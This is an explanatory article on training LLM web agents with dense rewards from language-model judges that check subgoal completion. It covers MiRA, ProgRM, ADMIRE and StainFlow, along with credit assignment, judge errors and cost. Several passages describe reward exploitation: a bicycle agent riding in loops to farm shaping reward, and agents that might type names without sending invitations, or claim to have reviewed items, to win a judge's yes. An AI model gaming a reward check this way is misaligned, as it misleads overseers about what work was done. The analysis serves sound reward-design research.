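# Subgoal completion judged by a language model as dense reward for training LLM agents

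## Why an agent needs reward before the end of the task

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting in a software environment, one action at a time. On a website, the actions are clicking, typing, scrolling and a command that ends the attempt. After each action, the model receives the new page and chooses the next action. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that led to higher reward. Usually the only reward comes at the end and depends on whether the task succeeded. With subgoal-based reward, a second language model checks after each action which intermediate stages of the task are complete, and the agent receives a small reward whenever its progress increases.

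*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the most fully documented version, a Google DeepMind method named MiRA. Its agents work on WebArena, a set of simulated websites that includes a forum, a shop and a copy of GitLab, a site for hosting code. One GitLab task is to create a public project named "awesome-llms" and add the users primer, convexegg and abishek as members.

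An agent asked to create a public project and invite three people to it might make a ten-step attempt. It opens the menu for new items (step 1) and the new-project page (2), types the name (3), sets the visibility to public (4) and creates the project (5). It then opens the members page (6), invites primer (7) and convexegg (8), and types "abishek" into the invitation box (9). At step 10 it ends the attempt without clicking the button that sends the last invitation, so it fails the task by one click.

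### Reward, return and advantage

The rest of the subject needs a small vocabulary.

- A run, or trajectory, is one attempt from first observation to last action: $s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T$. The state $s_t$ is what the agent has to go on at step $t$. In MiRA that means the actions so far plus the current page $o_t$, so $s_t = [a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t]$.
- The policy is the agent considered as a rule for choosing actions: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$.
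- An outcome reward is a single reward at the end: $r_T = 1$ for success and $0$ for failure, with $r_t = 0$ at every earlier step.
- Discounting shrinks a reward by a factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for each step of waiting. The return is the discounted sum of all rewards from step $t$ onwards: $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$
- The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on average: $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. With an outcome reward and no discounting, this is just the chance of success.
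- The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in that state: $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking $a$ in $s$.

Training raises the probability of actions with a positive estimated advantage and lowers it for actions with a negative one, so it depends heavily on the accuracy of the estimate. The advantage is harder to estimate when the reward comes many steps after the action. Wang and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.9, so a success at step 10 contributes about 0.39 to the return at step 1, and a success at step 50 contributes about 0.006. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, put typical runs on graphical interfaces at 50 to 200 steps.

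### Nine good actions and one bad one

The awesome-llms run receives zero reward at every step. The effect on its nine correct actions depends on the training algorithm. In GRPO, a popular choice, the trainer samples a group of runs on the same task and compares each run's reward with the group's average. As *GraphHCA* (2026) points out, every action in a run then receives the same advantage. Suppose four out of eight runs succeed. The average is 0.5, so the failed run is 0.5 below it, and training makes all ten of its actions less likely, including creating the project. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this "credit assignment" problem, describes a similar case in which one wrong tool call at turn 3 brings the same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it. Training on successful runs may also reinforce redundant actions that contributed little, as *Learning from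 Environmental Feedback* (2026) notes. If all eight runs fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

Opening the new-project page also occurs in successful runs, where training makes it more likely, so over enough runs the good actions should become more likely overall. The problem is mostly noise, which means training needs more runs. Zhang accepts that using one advantage for the whole response works, though crudely, when responses are short. But agent runs are long (Zhang cites one software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens), and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), another survey, describes outcome-only reward as growing sparser and noisier per step as tasks lengthen. A trainer also can't easily go back to step 9 and try several continuations to see which action mattered. *ProgRM* (2025), which trains phone agents, observes that interface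 simulators are heavy and often cannot restore an earlier state.

The standard remedy is a value critic, a model that predicts the chance of final success from each state. If a good critic put the chance of success at 0.9 after step 9, the premature exit would get an advantage of about −0.9, and the earlier actions would not be penalized for it. But the critic has to learn those predictions from the same sparse outcomes, and *GraphHCA* adds that training one at the scale of an LLM takes a lot of compute. Subgoals draw on another language model's existing knowledge of how such tasks usually go, so that knowledge doesn't have to be learned from outcomes.

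Rewarding subgoals is slightly different from credit assignment, which estimates which actions were responsible for the outcome. Zhang separates reward shaping, the general name for adding hand-made or learned rewards along the way, from credit assignment because it supplies a related signal without making that estimate. For example, a checklist may count creating a project as progress even if the agent gave it the wrong name and the run can no longer succeed.

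### How agents fail before training

Wang and colleagues began by asking how existing web agents go wrong. They had a smaller Google model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, read through recorded runs. A run counted as a failure only if the benchmark's own final check rejected it. The analyser then sorted the failures by fixed rules in a strict order of priority:

1. Wrong termination: the agent ended the run, and the final check found its answer incorrect.
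2. Stuck midway: the last several actions were identical, or a short sequence of actions and states kept repeating.
3. No reasonable attempt: the agent gave up almost at once, began by clicking something irrelevant, or reached the right page and never tried to end the run.
4. Others, including system errors.

The invented run above would belong to the first class, getting stuck midway, which was the most common failure in real runs for all three models compared: Gemini-2.5-Pro, the open model Gemma, and Gemma after imitation training on demonstrations. Wang and colleagues put its share at roughly 42% to 49%. These look like shares of all runs rather than of failures, because Gemini-2.5-Pro's four classes add up to only 75% and it succeeded on 23% of tasks. On that reading, getting stuck midway accounted for about 64% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's failures. The figure for the imitation-trained Gemma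 is less certain, since a later comparison in the same paper gives about 33%.

To test the sorting, the researchers labelled 40 failures by hand, ten per class. The analyser's labels matched theirs for all ten loops, all ten wrong terminations, eight of the failures to attempt, and nine of the others. These results are encouraging, but with only ten examples per class, even a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of one in five.

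The analyser also compared failed runs with successful ones on the same task to find the first step at which they differed in substance. In one task, the agent had to locate on a map a Pennsylvania college where the television series *The Chair* was filmed. At step 3 it opened the page for a 2007 film of the same name, and the rest of the run followed from that click. An outcome reward would not have indicated that the run went wrong at step 3.

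Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents lack planning, and they expect subgoal signals to help most with the loops. This seems plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Neither version of Gemma had yet been through the web-task reinforcement learning that MiRA is meant to improve, so their loops are not evidence that sparse reward causes looping. A model may also repeat a click because it misreads the page. An agent counts as "stuck midway" if it repeats itself, however far it has got, so the category includes agents that loop on the first page. Subgoal reward may do little for those agents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that when an agent cannot reach even the first subgoal, it gets no subgoal reward and training relies on the outcome alone.

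### Earlier ways of paying for progress

Rewarding progress is much older than language models, and so is its main problem. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded movement towards the goal, the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the extra reward. They showed that an extra reward based on the change in a score of the state leaves the best policy unchanged, but someone still had to write that score by hand for every new task.

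Work on mathematics replaced the handwritten score with a learned one. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each line of reasoning. The two methods produced similar rates of wrong final answers, 23.5% and 22.3% respectively in the simplest comparison. But among solutions with a correct answer, at least 12.4% contained reasoning mistakes when models were trained directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% under the best step-based method. Feedback on steps improved the reasoning more than the accuracy of the answers, so denser reward may not make an agent succeed more often.

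Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a larger benefit from step-level feedback on harder problems. They trained a reward model on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps and used it to choose among many candidate solutions to each problem, solving 78.2% of a test set. They attribute the result to easier credit assignment, because a step label shows exactly where the first mistake is. They did not use the reward model to train the solver by reinforcement learning, so their result doesn't show what happens when a model optimises against such a score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that step rewards are harder to collect than outcome rewards and easier to exploit if badly specified.

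Human labels are expensive, so it was natural to try using a language model as the labeller. In *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* (2024), Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues did this in KeyRoom, a small game in which a character must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. They showed open-weight LLMs 256 single moves as text, each with the screen before and after, and asked which subgoals the move had achieved. A human annotator judged that 171 of the moves had completed a subgoal.

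Given the two subgoals (pick up the key, unlock the door) and the full game screen, Llama-3-70B raised only 3 false alarms but missed 86 of the 171 completions. When Pignatelli and colleagues had it propose the subgoals as well, it caught 165 of the 171 completions but raised false alarms in 66 of the 85 cases without one. Its F1 score, which reflects both kinds of error, rose from 0.66 to 0.82, and they describe the results as promising. It is doubtful that this improvement makes a better reward signal, since each false alarm would reward the agent for nothing. They acknowledge that some of the false alarms may not be mistakes, because the model could be marking a sensible subgoal that was not on the human's list. They ran no reinforcement learning, so it remained unclear whether judgements of this quality would help an agent learn.

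Later work trained agents for phones and websites. *ProgRM* argued that outcome reward penalises the valuable steps of failed runs, and trained phone agents on gains in predicted progress. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) rewarded phone agents for reaching milestones and also tested its method, ADMIRE, on a simulated shop and a household game. MiRA, which shares an author with the KeyRoom study, applied the approach to WebArena's sites, where a Gemma model trained with MiRA reached a 43.0% success rate.

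### The procedure, and three ways for a judge to fail

Implementations differ a good deal in the details. In outline, the procedure has five steps.

1. Write the subgoals. A language model splits the task into a few intermediate states. MiRA's four for awesome-llms are to reach the new-project page, enter the name and set the visibility to public, finalise the project, and add the three members.
2. Check them. After every action a prompted language model, the judge, answers yes or no for each subgoal. A correct judge would mark the first complete after step 2 of the invented run, the second after step 4 and the third after step 5. The fourth would stay incomplete.
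3. Compute progress labels. A formula turns the answers into a number between 0 and 1 for each step. If the label is simply the share of subgoals complete, the run ends at 0.75.
4. Train the progress critic. Another model learns to predict the label from the current page and the actions so far.
5. Add the reward. The trainer multiplies each change in predicted progress by a small weight and adds it to the outcome reward. Creating the project can now earn something even though the run fails five steps later.

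The reward depends on the judge's yes/no answers. The judge may be wrong, for instance by marking the second subgoal complete while the project is still private. It may also be exploitable. If typing three names into the invitation box is enough for a yes on the fourth subgoal, training will favour agents that type the names and never send the invitations. This differs from ordinary error because a mistake that is rare in the runs the developers examined can become common once the agent earns reward for producing it. The judge may also be inconsistent across tasks. If it accepts a completed form on GitLab but requires a confirmation page in the shop, a score of 0.75 represents different amounts of work on the two sites, and an agent that trains on both gets more reward for the same work on GitLab.

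## Writing the subgoals and checking them

Some of a judge's mistakes come from how the subgoals are worded. "Add three members" could mean different things after two invitations have been sent, and a subgoal that mentions a particular menu will look incomplete if the agent took a shortcut. The wording therefore matters as much as how well the judge reads the page, and it depends on who writes the subgoals and what the writer has seen.

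### MiRA's four subgoals

In MiRA, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the subgoals before the agent acts. Wang and colleagues give the model the task instruction and a screenshot of the first page, and ask for exactly four concrete, high-level steps. They also tell it that agents solve WebArena tasks only by clicking, typing and navigating, never by recalling facts about the outside world.

The prompt also contains two worked examples for each kind of website. In one, the task is to create a private GitLab repository called "awesome_project" from a template. The sample answer is to find the "Create New" menu, select the template, enter the name and set the repository to private, then create it and confirm that its homepage appears. The subgoals for awesome-llms follow this pattern closely. Wang and colleagues shuffled the examples so that Gemini follows the meaning of the task instead of copying a fixed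 sequence of actions. They then compared the resulting subgoals with the outcomes of recorded runs and revised the prompt until they found the best version.

This method needs only one call per task, and it works even for a task that no agent has ever completed. However, Gemini sees only the first page, so its later subgoals depend on guesses about what the other pages look like. It also tends to write subgoals that describe actions rather than states. For example, when the task is to report the grand total of an invoice, the last subgoal is to identify the amount. Identifying a number doesn't change the page, so a judge can't tell from the page alone whether the agent has done it.

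Wang and colleagues give an example from a separate experiment without any training, in which Gemini operated the browser itself and kept track of its own subgoals. Gemini marked the subgoal of reviewing a list of to-do items on GitLab as complete because its own previous reasoning had listed the items. That may be a fair reading of "review", but if a training reward used the same standard, an agent would earn reward for writing that it had looked at the items.

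The number of subgoals is fixed to keep their spacing consistent, but four subgoals can still require very different amounts of work on different tasks.

### Milestones from successful runs

A developer can derive subgoals from successful runs instead of guessing them in advance. ProgRM identifies the steps that successful runs of the same task have in common. For example, if one agent reaches GitLab's new-project page through a menu and another through a dashboard button, ProgRM discards those clicks and keeps the shared step of filling in the form. Wang and colleagues report that successful web runs differ in their details but repeatedly include steps such as opening a menu, finding the repository and clicking "clone". However, if every successful run so far happened to scroll to the bottom of the page first, scrolling would count as a subgoal even if the task didn't require it.

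ADMIRE, the method of *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, needs only one successful run to begin. GPT-4o reads that run, including the screenshots, and lists the essential steps as milestones. When the agent later succeeds at the same task, GPT-4o compares the new run with the list and is prompted to keep the list unless the run clearly reveals a shorter or more precise set of steps. The milestones can therefore change as the agent finds better ways to complete the task.

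The paper tracks how often the agent hit each milestone on one task, deleting a note in the Markor app. With fixed milestones, the agent mostly hit the first two, and hits on the later ones dropped sharply. With updated milestones, it kept hitting all four until late in training. This is the desired behaviour, though on a single task.

Neither method provides milestones for tasks the agent has never completed, which is a serious drawback because extra reward would help most on those tasks. In ADMIRE's training, 83.8% of tasks had milestones by epoch 100 and 92.7% by the end. The remaining 7% or so, presumably among the hardest, never got any. Subgoals that a model writes from the first page are available even for tasks the agent has never completed.

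ADMIRE also replaces names, dates and file paths with blanks, so that a milestone list from one version of a task can be reused for others. A milestone such as "enter a name for the note" then no longer specifies the name, and the prompt for matching actions to milestones allows any value that fits the blank. On the awesome-llms task, a project called "awesome-lms" would hit the milestone for naming the project.

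### Several model roles, checklists and code

In *StainFlow*, Hao, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate system called OS-Themis. It waits until the run is complete, then uses four model roles, each prompted differently, to propose, select and verify milestones over several passes. The milestones therefore fit the actual run and depend less on one model's first idea of the task, but the models have to judge each step repeatedly.

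Web-Shepherd, a 2025 system for web agents, monitors runs against a checklist of subgoals. An advantage of a checklist is that it need not depend on the order of completion. MiRA's doesn't, because it counts how many subgoals are complete. ADMIRE instead keeps a pointer to the next milestone and ignores all later ones until the agent reaches it. This prevents credit for steps out of order, but one missed match can block credit for everything that follows. If the matcher failed to recognise that the agent had entered the project's name, creating the project and inviting the members would earn nothing further.

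A checkpoint can also be a piece of code. *INFINITEWEB* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to build websites for training agents, along with tasks and a program that scores each task. Because the model writes the site's code, it can add a line that records progress whenever a relevant function runs. For a shopping task, the site might record that the agent has searched, viewed a product, added it to the cart and checked out. The scoring program then takes a weighted sum of the checkpoints. For a newsletter sign-up, it tests whether the agent took the required actions, the site stored a proper record, and the process reached its confirmation.

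For awesome-llms, such a program would look up the project's members in the database and find two of the three. It doesn't need to interpret a screenshot, gives the same answer every time, and costs almost nothing to run. Building the site costs more, and Zhang and colleagues put it at 1.93 US dollars and a median of about 20 minutes.

Partial credit also increased the number of tasks that could provide a training signal. GRPO can learn from a task only if the agent's attempts at it receive different scores. When an agent attempted 4,000 generated tasks four times each, the scores differed on 174 tasks with pass-or-fail scoring and on 767 with partial credit. That is 4.4 times as many, though still under a fifth of the total, and the better attempt didn't necessarily get the higher score.

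Checking subgoals with code requires access to the site's internals, which a developer can have for a generated website or a private copy of GitLab but not for somebody else's shop. A language model can also write a faulty check. Zhang and colleagues reduce the risk of faulty sites by testing the functions that the tasks need and having the model revise the code until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. Code seems the better choice for plain facts, such as who is a member of a project, when the developer controls the site. A prompted judge is more useful when the developer can see only the pages.

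### When the agent takes another route

The main objection to any fixed list of subgoals is that most tasks have several good solutions. Hao and colleagues point out that an agent on a phone may reach the same place through search, a share menu or its recent history. A list based on one route gives too little credit for progress on another, or rewards planned steps unrelated to what the agent achieved.

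On GitLab, an agent might create awesome-llms as a private project and make it public later in the settings. MiRA's second subgoal is to enter the name and set the visibility to public. The agent never completes this subgoal if the judge interprets it as an instruction for filling in the form, but completes it late if the judge interprets it as a state (the project has this name and is public). Writing subgoals as states rather than actions therefore removes part of the problem. The fourth subgoal has a similar flaw, because it specifies adding the members "in members page" when it only matters that they are members.

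Agents may often succeed by valid routes that skip some subgoals. In a test by Wang and colleagues, only about 60% of successful runs were judged to have completed every subgoal. They attribute the rest to such routes, which is plausible, but the judge may also have missed some completions, and the figure doesn't separate the two.

*StainFlow* replies to the objection by tracking things instead of steps. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, first lists two to ten "entities" that one can recognise in a screenshot. For awesome-llms these might be the project, its visibility setting and the three usernames. After each step, the model reports which entities are visible, how confident it is, and what state each is in. Every entity $i$ then gets a number between 0 and 1, its "stain":

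$$s_{t,i} = \begin{cases} c_{t,i} & \text{if the entity is visible at step } t,\\ \gamma_i \, s_{t-1,i} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $c_{t,i}$ is the model's confidence and $\gamma_i$ sets how fast the number fades. Hao and colleagues use 0.8 for lasting context, such as the open app, and 0.5 for everything else. If "primer" appears at step 7 with a confidence of 0.96 and then leaves the screen, its stain falls to 0.48 at step 8 and 0.24 at step 9.

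A step becomes a candidate for credit if some entity's stain is at least 0.9 or has changed since the previous step. In a second call, the model then checks that entity's screenshots to judge whether the step established something new. An agent that invites the user primer from an unusual page would still get credit, because the username and its state change in the same way.

This answers the objection better than a list of steps does, but it is less objective than Hao and colleagues suggest. A model still selects which things matter, although it can add new ones during the run. The tracking also filters out very little. Any change in a stain is enough, so the fading of "primer" makes steps 8 and 9 candidates too. The second call, an ordinary prompted judgement, does nearly all the sorting.

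It is also unclear how much harm a fixed list does in practice. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* compared updated milestones with fixed ones written by people. With updated milestones, the larger agent solved about three more of 116 phone tasks but did slightly worse on a second benchmark. For tasks with one obvious route, a short list of states is probably good enough.

### What counts as complete

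The awesome-llms run shows why a yes/no question has to say whether part of a subgoal counts. The agent sends two of the three invitations (steps 7 and 8) and only types the third name (step 9). A judge could read the fourth subgoal in at least three ways:

| Reading of "add three members" | After step 7 | After step 8 | After step 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has added at least one of them | yes | yes | yes |
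| All three names appear on the page | no | no | yes |
| All three are in the project's member list | no | no | no |

Under the loosest reading, the agent gets full credit at step 7 and no further reward for the other two invitations. If the judge only checks for the names, the unsent invitation counts as a success. The strict reading is correct but gives no reward for steps 7 and 8, even though both made progress. One fix is to write a separate subgoal for each member, but then half of the six subgoals would be about invitations. Another is to ask the judge how many of the three are in the list and give a third of the credit for each.

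Published prompts vary in how much guidance they give on partial completion. Wang and colleagues print a yes-or-no prompt for judging whether an agent's whole run was successful, and they use the same prompt for subgoals. It has no rule about partial completion, although they also show the subgoal judge worked examples, which may supply one.

The matching prompt in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* is clearer about partial completion. It requires a "no" if the action covers only part of the milestone or leaves doubt about completion. But ADMIRE, the paper's method, uses this prompt only for a comparison. During training it measures the similarity between two sentences instead, which provides no way to apply the rule about partial completion.

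*StainFlow* has the most explicit instructions. Its prompt tells the model to distinguish an entity that the agent has edited from one whose change it has saved or sent, and to give no credit for a selected field, an unsaved edit or an open menu. To judge a whole run, the model has to list every requirement and mark it as satisfied, violated or impossible to verify, and the run passes only if all are satisfied. These rules would handle step 9 correctly, provided the model follows them. Most of them could be added to any judge's prompt. For the fourth subgoal, a usable question might be: "Does the member list contain primer, convexegg and abishek? Answer no if any of them is missing or if the agent has only typed the name."

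### What the judge sees

Wang and colleagues' published prompt gives the judge the goal, the agent's actions so far and the current page, as a screenshot or simplified HTML, but no earlier pages. The current page is often enough. For example, the page after step 5 shows that the project exists. By step 9, however, the members page may not show whether the project is public. The judge would then have to rely on the recorded click at step 4, which shows what the agent tried to do but not how the site responded.

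In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) preserve that evidence as short text messages. They train agents on live websites, and their software compares the page before and after each action and writes a message about the result, for instance that a new tab opened or that the text in a field doesn't match what the agent typed. Their judge, which assesses whole runs, receives these messages together with the actions, the recent screenshots and the agent's final answer. The messages take up far less room than images. Yang and colleagues note that a 30-step run with all its screenshots can be too long even for models that accept 64,000 tokens.

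ADMIRE's matcher uses a small language model, Sentence-BERT, to convert the milestone and a description of the agent's action into vectors. The milestone counts as hit if their cosine similarity is above 0.75. This is very fast, but the matcher has no access to the page, so it relies on the description of what the agent did. If the agent clicks "invite" and the site rejects the invitation, the description may still match.

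How much history a judge needs is hard to measure directly. Hao and colleagues compared several ways of judging whole runs, using a benchmark recorded on phones, desktop computers and websites. The open model Qwen3.5-27B recognised 45% of the successful runs when given only the last two screenshots, and 88% when given as many as would fit. Its positive verdicts were about equally reliable in both cases. The prompts also differed, so history may not explain the whole gap. Judging one subgoal should also take less evidence than judging the entire task.

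They also measured the distance between the first and last screenshots that their method had linked as relevant to each candidate step. The average was usually more than ten steps on Ubuntu, Android, Windows and macOS, and more than 7.6 on websites. The highest average was 14.1, on macOS. A judge that sees only one step on either side of the candidate covers a distance of two steps.

These figures probably overstate what a judge needs. The method links every step at which an entity's stain changes, and the formula as written includes steps where the entity has merely faded from view. Removing the distant screenshots is a better test. When Hao and colleagues replaced the linked screenshots with the fixed window of one step on either side, the trained agent solved about three fewer of 116 phone tasks. Distant evidence seems to help, but the effect in this one comparison was small.

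### Judging during the run or afterwards

MiRA's judge checks the subgoals at every step of a run after the run has ended. Waiting until then doesn't slow training, because the trainer updates the agent only after collecting the runs. Live checks are necessary only when the agent itself uses the answers. In the experiment where Gemini tracked its own subgoals, live checking slowed it to an average of nearly 17 seconds per step.

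A judge that waits before assessing a step can also use what happened next. If the agent clicks "create project" and the next page shows an error, the click achieved nothing. *StainFlow* prompts its judge to reject a step if later screenshots show that the action failed, went to the wrong target or was undone.

Evidence that a subgoal is complete can appear after a later action than the one that completed it. Suppose the agent invites a new member, but the members page shows that member only after the agent reloads it. A judge that examines each page in turn will first answer yes after the reload, so the reward will go to the reload instead of the invitation. A judge that sees later pages can credit the invitation, but it must be prompted to identify when the agent completed the subgoal, not just whether the current page shows that it is complete.

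### What it costs to check every step

A typical training run by Yang and colleagues needs 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1, which cost about 545 US dollars, or roughly 1.3 cents per call. These calls judge whole agent runs. Checking every step multiplies the number of calls by the number of steps in a run, and asking about each subgoal separately multiplies it again by the number of subgoals.

Prompting a language model also takes longer. ProgRM reports 5.7 to 8.5 seconds per call, compared with 0.05 seconds for a trained model that predicts progress. The table combines these figures for 43,200 runs of ten steps with four subgoals each.

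| What the judge answers | Calls | Cost (US dollars) | Total judging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question per run | 43,200 | 545 | 3 to 4 days |
| One question per step, covering all four subgoals | 432,000 | 5,455 | 28 to 43 days |
| A separate question per step and subgoal | 1,728,000 | 21,820 | 114 to 170 days |

This is a rough estimate, since it combines two projects with different models and assumes that every call costs the same. A question about one step may need fewer screenshots and so cost less. Making many calls at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost. For runs of 30 steps, the figures in the lower two rows triple. The trained model would need about six hours for the 432,000 steps in the middle row.

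*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* measured a smaller slowdown. A training epoch took 167 seconds with outcome reward alone, 188 with ADMIRE's sentence matching, and 388 with GPT-4o judging every step from the screenshots before and after it. The judge only slightly more than doubled the training time because running the phones and updating the agent also take time. On 500 pairs of milestones and actions, the sentence matcher took 11 seconds and GPT-4o took 780, though the matcher was slightly less accurate (81.3% against 85.4%).

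There are several ways to use less compute while keeping a large judge. A single call can check all four subgoals, though the model may check each one less carefully. The judge can skip subgoals it has already marked complete. MiRA computes progress labels only for successful runs, so failed runs need no subgoal checks. *StainFlow* needs at most two calls per step, and the first can run while the agent is still working.

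A trainer could also use binary search to find the step where the agent completed a subgoal, instead of checking every step. The judge first checks the end of the run. If the subgoal is complete there, the judge checks the middle, then keeps halving the range that contains the completing step. For a ten-step run, this takes at most five calls per subgoal instead of ten, and only one if the agent never completed it. The search works only if a completed subgoal stays complete, so an agent that creates a project and later deletes it would cause errors.

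The larger saving comes from distillation, training a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's answers. Yang and colleagues distilled a judge with 8 billion parameters that performs as well as the GPT-based one, and they put the saving at the full 545 dollars per experiment. Developers still have to pay for the hardware that runs the smaller model. Their judge assesses whole runs, so it is unclear whether a model of that size can check single subgoals as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

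MiRA's progress critic is also a distilled judge, but it predicts the progress score instead of the yes/no answers. It is based on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and lets the trainer compute the reward for each step without calling Gemini. The original judge is still needed, because Wang and colleagues keep training the critic on new runs as the agent improves, and those runs have to be checked for subgoal completion.

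## Turning yes/no checks into progress scores

The judge gives several yes/no answers after each step, but the progress critic is trained on a single number. Counting completed subgoals is easy, but scoring the steps between two subgoals is harder, because the count stays the same whether the agent is getting closer to the next one or clicking aimlessly.

### The count and the key steps

Wang and colleagues write the judge's answers at step $t$ as a completion vector, $\mathbf{z}_t = (z_{t,1}, \dots, z_{t,K})$, where $K$ is the number of subgoals. The entry $z_{t,k}$ is 1 if the agent has completed the $k$-th subgoal and 0 otherwise. The count $c_t$ is the sum of the entries, and a key step is one where the count rises ($c_t > c_{t-1}$).

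MiRA labels only successful runs, and the invented awesome-llms run failed. Suppose instead that the agent sends the third invitation at step 9 and ends the attempt at step 10. If the judge is correct, the vector is (0, 0, 0, 0) after step 1, (1, 0, 0, 0) after step 2 and (1, 1, 1, 1) after step 9. The key steps are 2, 4, 5 and 9.

### MiRA's formula

Dividing the count by $K$ would give a label that jumps at each key step and is flat in between. Wang and colleagues wanted something smoother, so they draw a straight line from each key step to the next. Let $t_j$ be the step at which the count reaches $j$, with $t_0 = 0$. For a step $t$ between $t_j$ and $t_{j+1}$, the progress label is

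$$p_t^* = \frac{j + u_t}{K}, \qquad u_t = \frac{t - t_j}{t_{j+1} - t_j},$$

where $u_t$ is the fraction of the way from one key step to the next. Step 3 of the example is halfway between the key steps 2 and 4, so $j = 1$, $u_3 = 0.5$ and the label is 1.5/4 = 0.375.

Wang and colleagues make an exception for the last segment, extending it to the end of the run by replacing $t_K$ with the final step $T$. The fourth subgoal is complete at step 9, but the label only reaches 1 at step 10. Step 7 is two fifths of the way from step 5 to step 10, so its label is (3 + 2/5)/4 = 0.85.

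This "anchoring" allows for what an agent often still has to do after the last subgoal, such as scrolling down to check the result or ending the attempt. In Wang and colleagues' example, the check for the last of three subgoals passes at step 6 and the run ends at step 9. Without anchoring, the label would be 1 from step 6 onwards, and the agent would earn no progress by finishing. The precaution is sensible, since some untrained agents reached the right page and never tried to end the run.

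Anchoring also makes the timing of the last tick irrelevant. The judge could mark the fourth subgoal complete at step 6, 9 or 10, and all ten labels would be the same, because only the first three ticks affect them. If a task had a single subgoal, the label would be $t/T$, the share of the run that has passed, regardless of when the judge ticked it.

### ProgRM's recipes and staircase

*ProgRM* needs no judge because it takes the key steps from what successful runs have in common. It computes the longest common subsequence of two successful runs, which is the longest list of actions that occurs in both in the same order, possibly with other actions in between. If a second agent reached the new-project page with one click and then took the same last eight actions as the first, the procedure would be as follows:

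1. Measure how similar the runs are. The similarity is the length of the common subsequence divided by the length of the shorter run, here 8/9 or 0.89. Runs go into the same group if every pair has a similarity above 0.6, so that different ways of doing the task stay apart.
2. Extract a "recipe" from each group, consisting of the actions its runs share. An exact comparison of many runs at once would take too long, so the program compares two runs, then compares the result with the third, and so on.
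3. Match each run that needs labels to the recipe it completes the largest share of. The steps that match are its key steps.
4. Label the key steps by their position in the recipe. A step that matches the third of eight actions gets 3/8. Every other step keeps the label of the key step before it.

Two agents rarely type exactly the same sentence, so typed text can match partially, based on the Sentence-BERT similarity between the two texts. Most other actions must be identical to match. Waiting counts as only 0.4 of a match, so idle steps influence the recipe less, but pauses that the task may need are not removed.

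The recipe for awesome-llms would have eight steps instead of four, and each invitation would count separately. But the algorithm, like ADMIRE's matcher, compares actions and doesn't check what they achieved.

Labelling by position can also give a failed run a label of 1. The original failed run contains every action in the recipe except the third invitation. Its step 10 is the command that ends the attempt, which is the eighth and last action in the recipe, so that step would be labelled 8/8. The phone agents in *ProgRM* had no such command, but agents on WebArena do.

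If a benchmark already rewards milestones, ProgRM can use them as key steps. At key steps, a progress model trained on labels from the benchmark's milestones was off by 0.036 on average, and one trained on recipes was off by 0.126. The comparison favours the benchmark's milestones, because they also defined the correct answers. Even so, an average error of 0.126 is about half the distance between consecutive subgoals on a task with four.

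Keeping the last value works equally well with a judge's ticks, so the labels can be compared directly. The table shows the labels for the successful run.

| Step | Action | Subgoals complete | Interpolated (MiRA) | Staircase | $t/T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the menu | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Open the new-project page | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Type the name | 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
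| 4 | Set visibility to public | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | Create the project | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 6 | Open the members page | 3 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 7 | Invite primer | 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 8 | Invite convexegg | 3 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 9 | Invite abishek | 4 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | End the attempt | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The staircase also works for failed runs, and *ProgRM* uses it for them. The original awesome-llms run would rise to 0.75 at step 5 and stay there. Interpolation has no endpoint after step 5, because the agent never reaches the fourth subgoal, and using the end of the run as the endpoint would give the failed run a final label of 1. Wang and colleagues' formula is therefore hard to apply to failed runs, though they say they exclude them because such runs often stop early or contain detours.

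### Steps that achieve nothing

The label $t/T$ counts every action as the same amount of progress. *ProgRM* rejects it because agents take "hollow" steps that don't advance the task. The same problem occurs in robotics. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score a robot's progress in folding T-shirts. Flattening the shirt takes much longer in some recordings than in others, so labels based on elapsed time could give a fully flattened shirt a progress value anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

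SARM's remedy resembles MiRA's. People mark where each stage begins and ends, and the label rises linearly within the stage. MiRA's formula likewise amounts to $t/T$ applied separately to each segment. Both still assume that progress is proportional to time, but only within each stage or segment.

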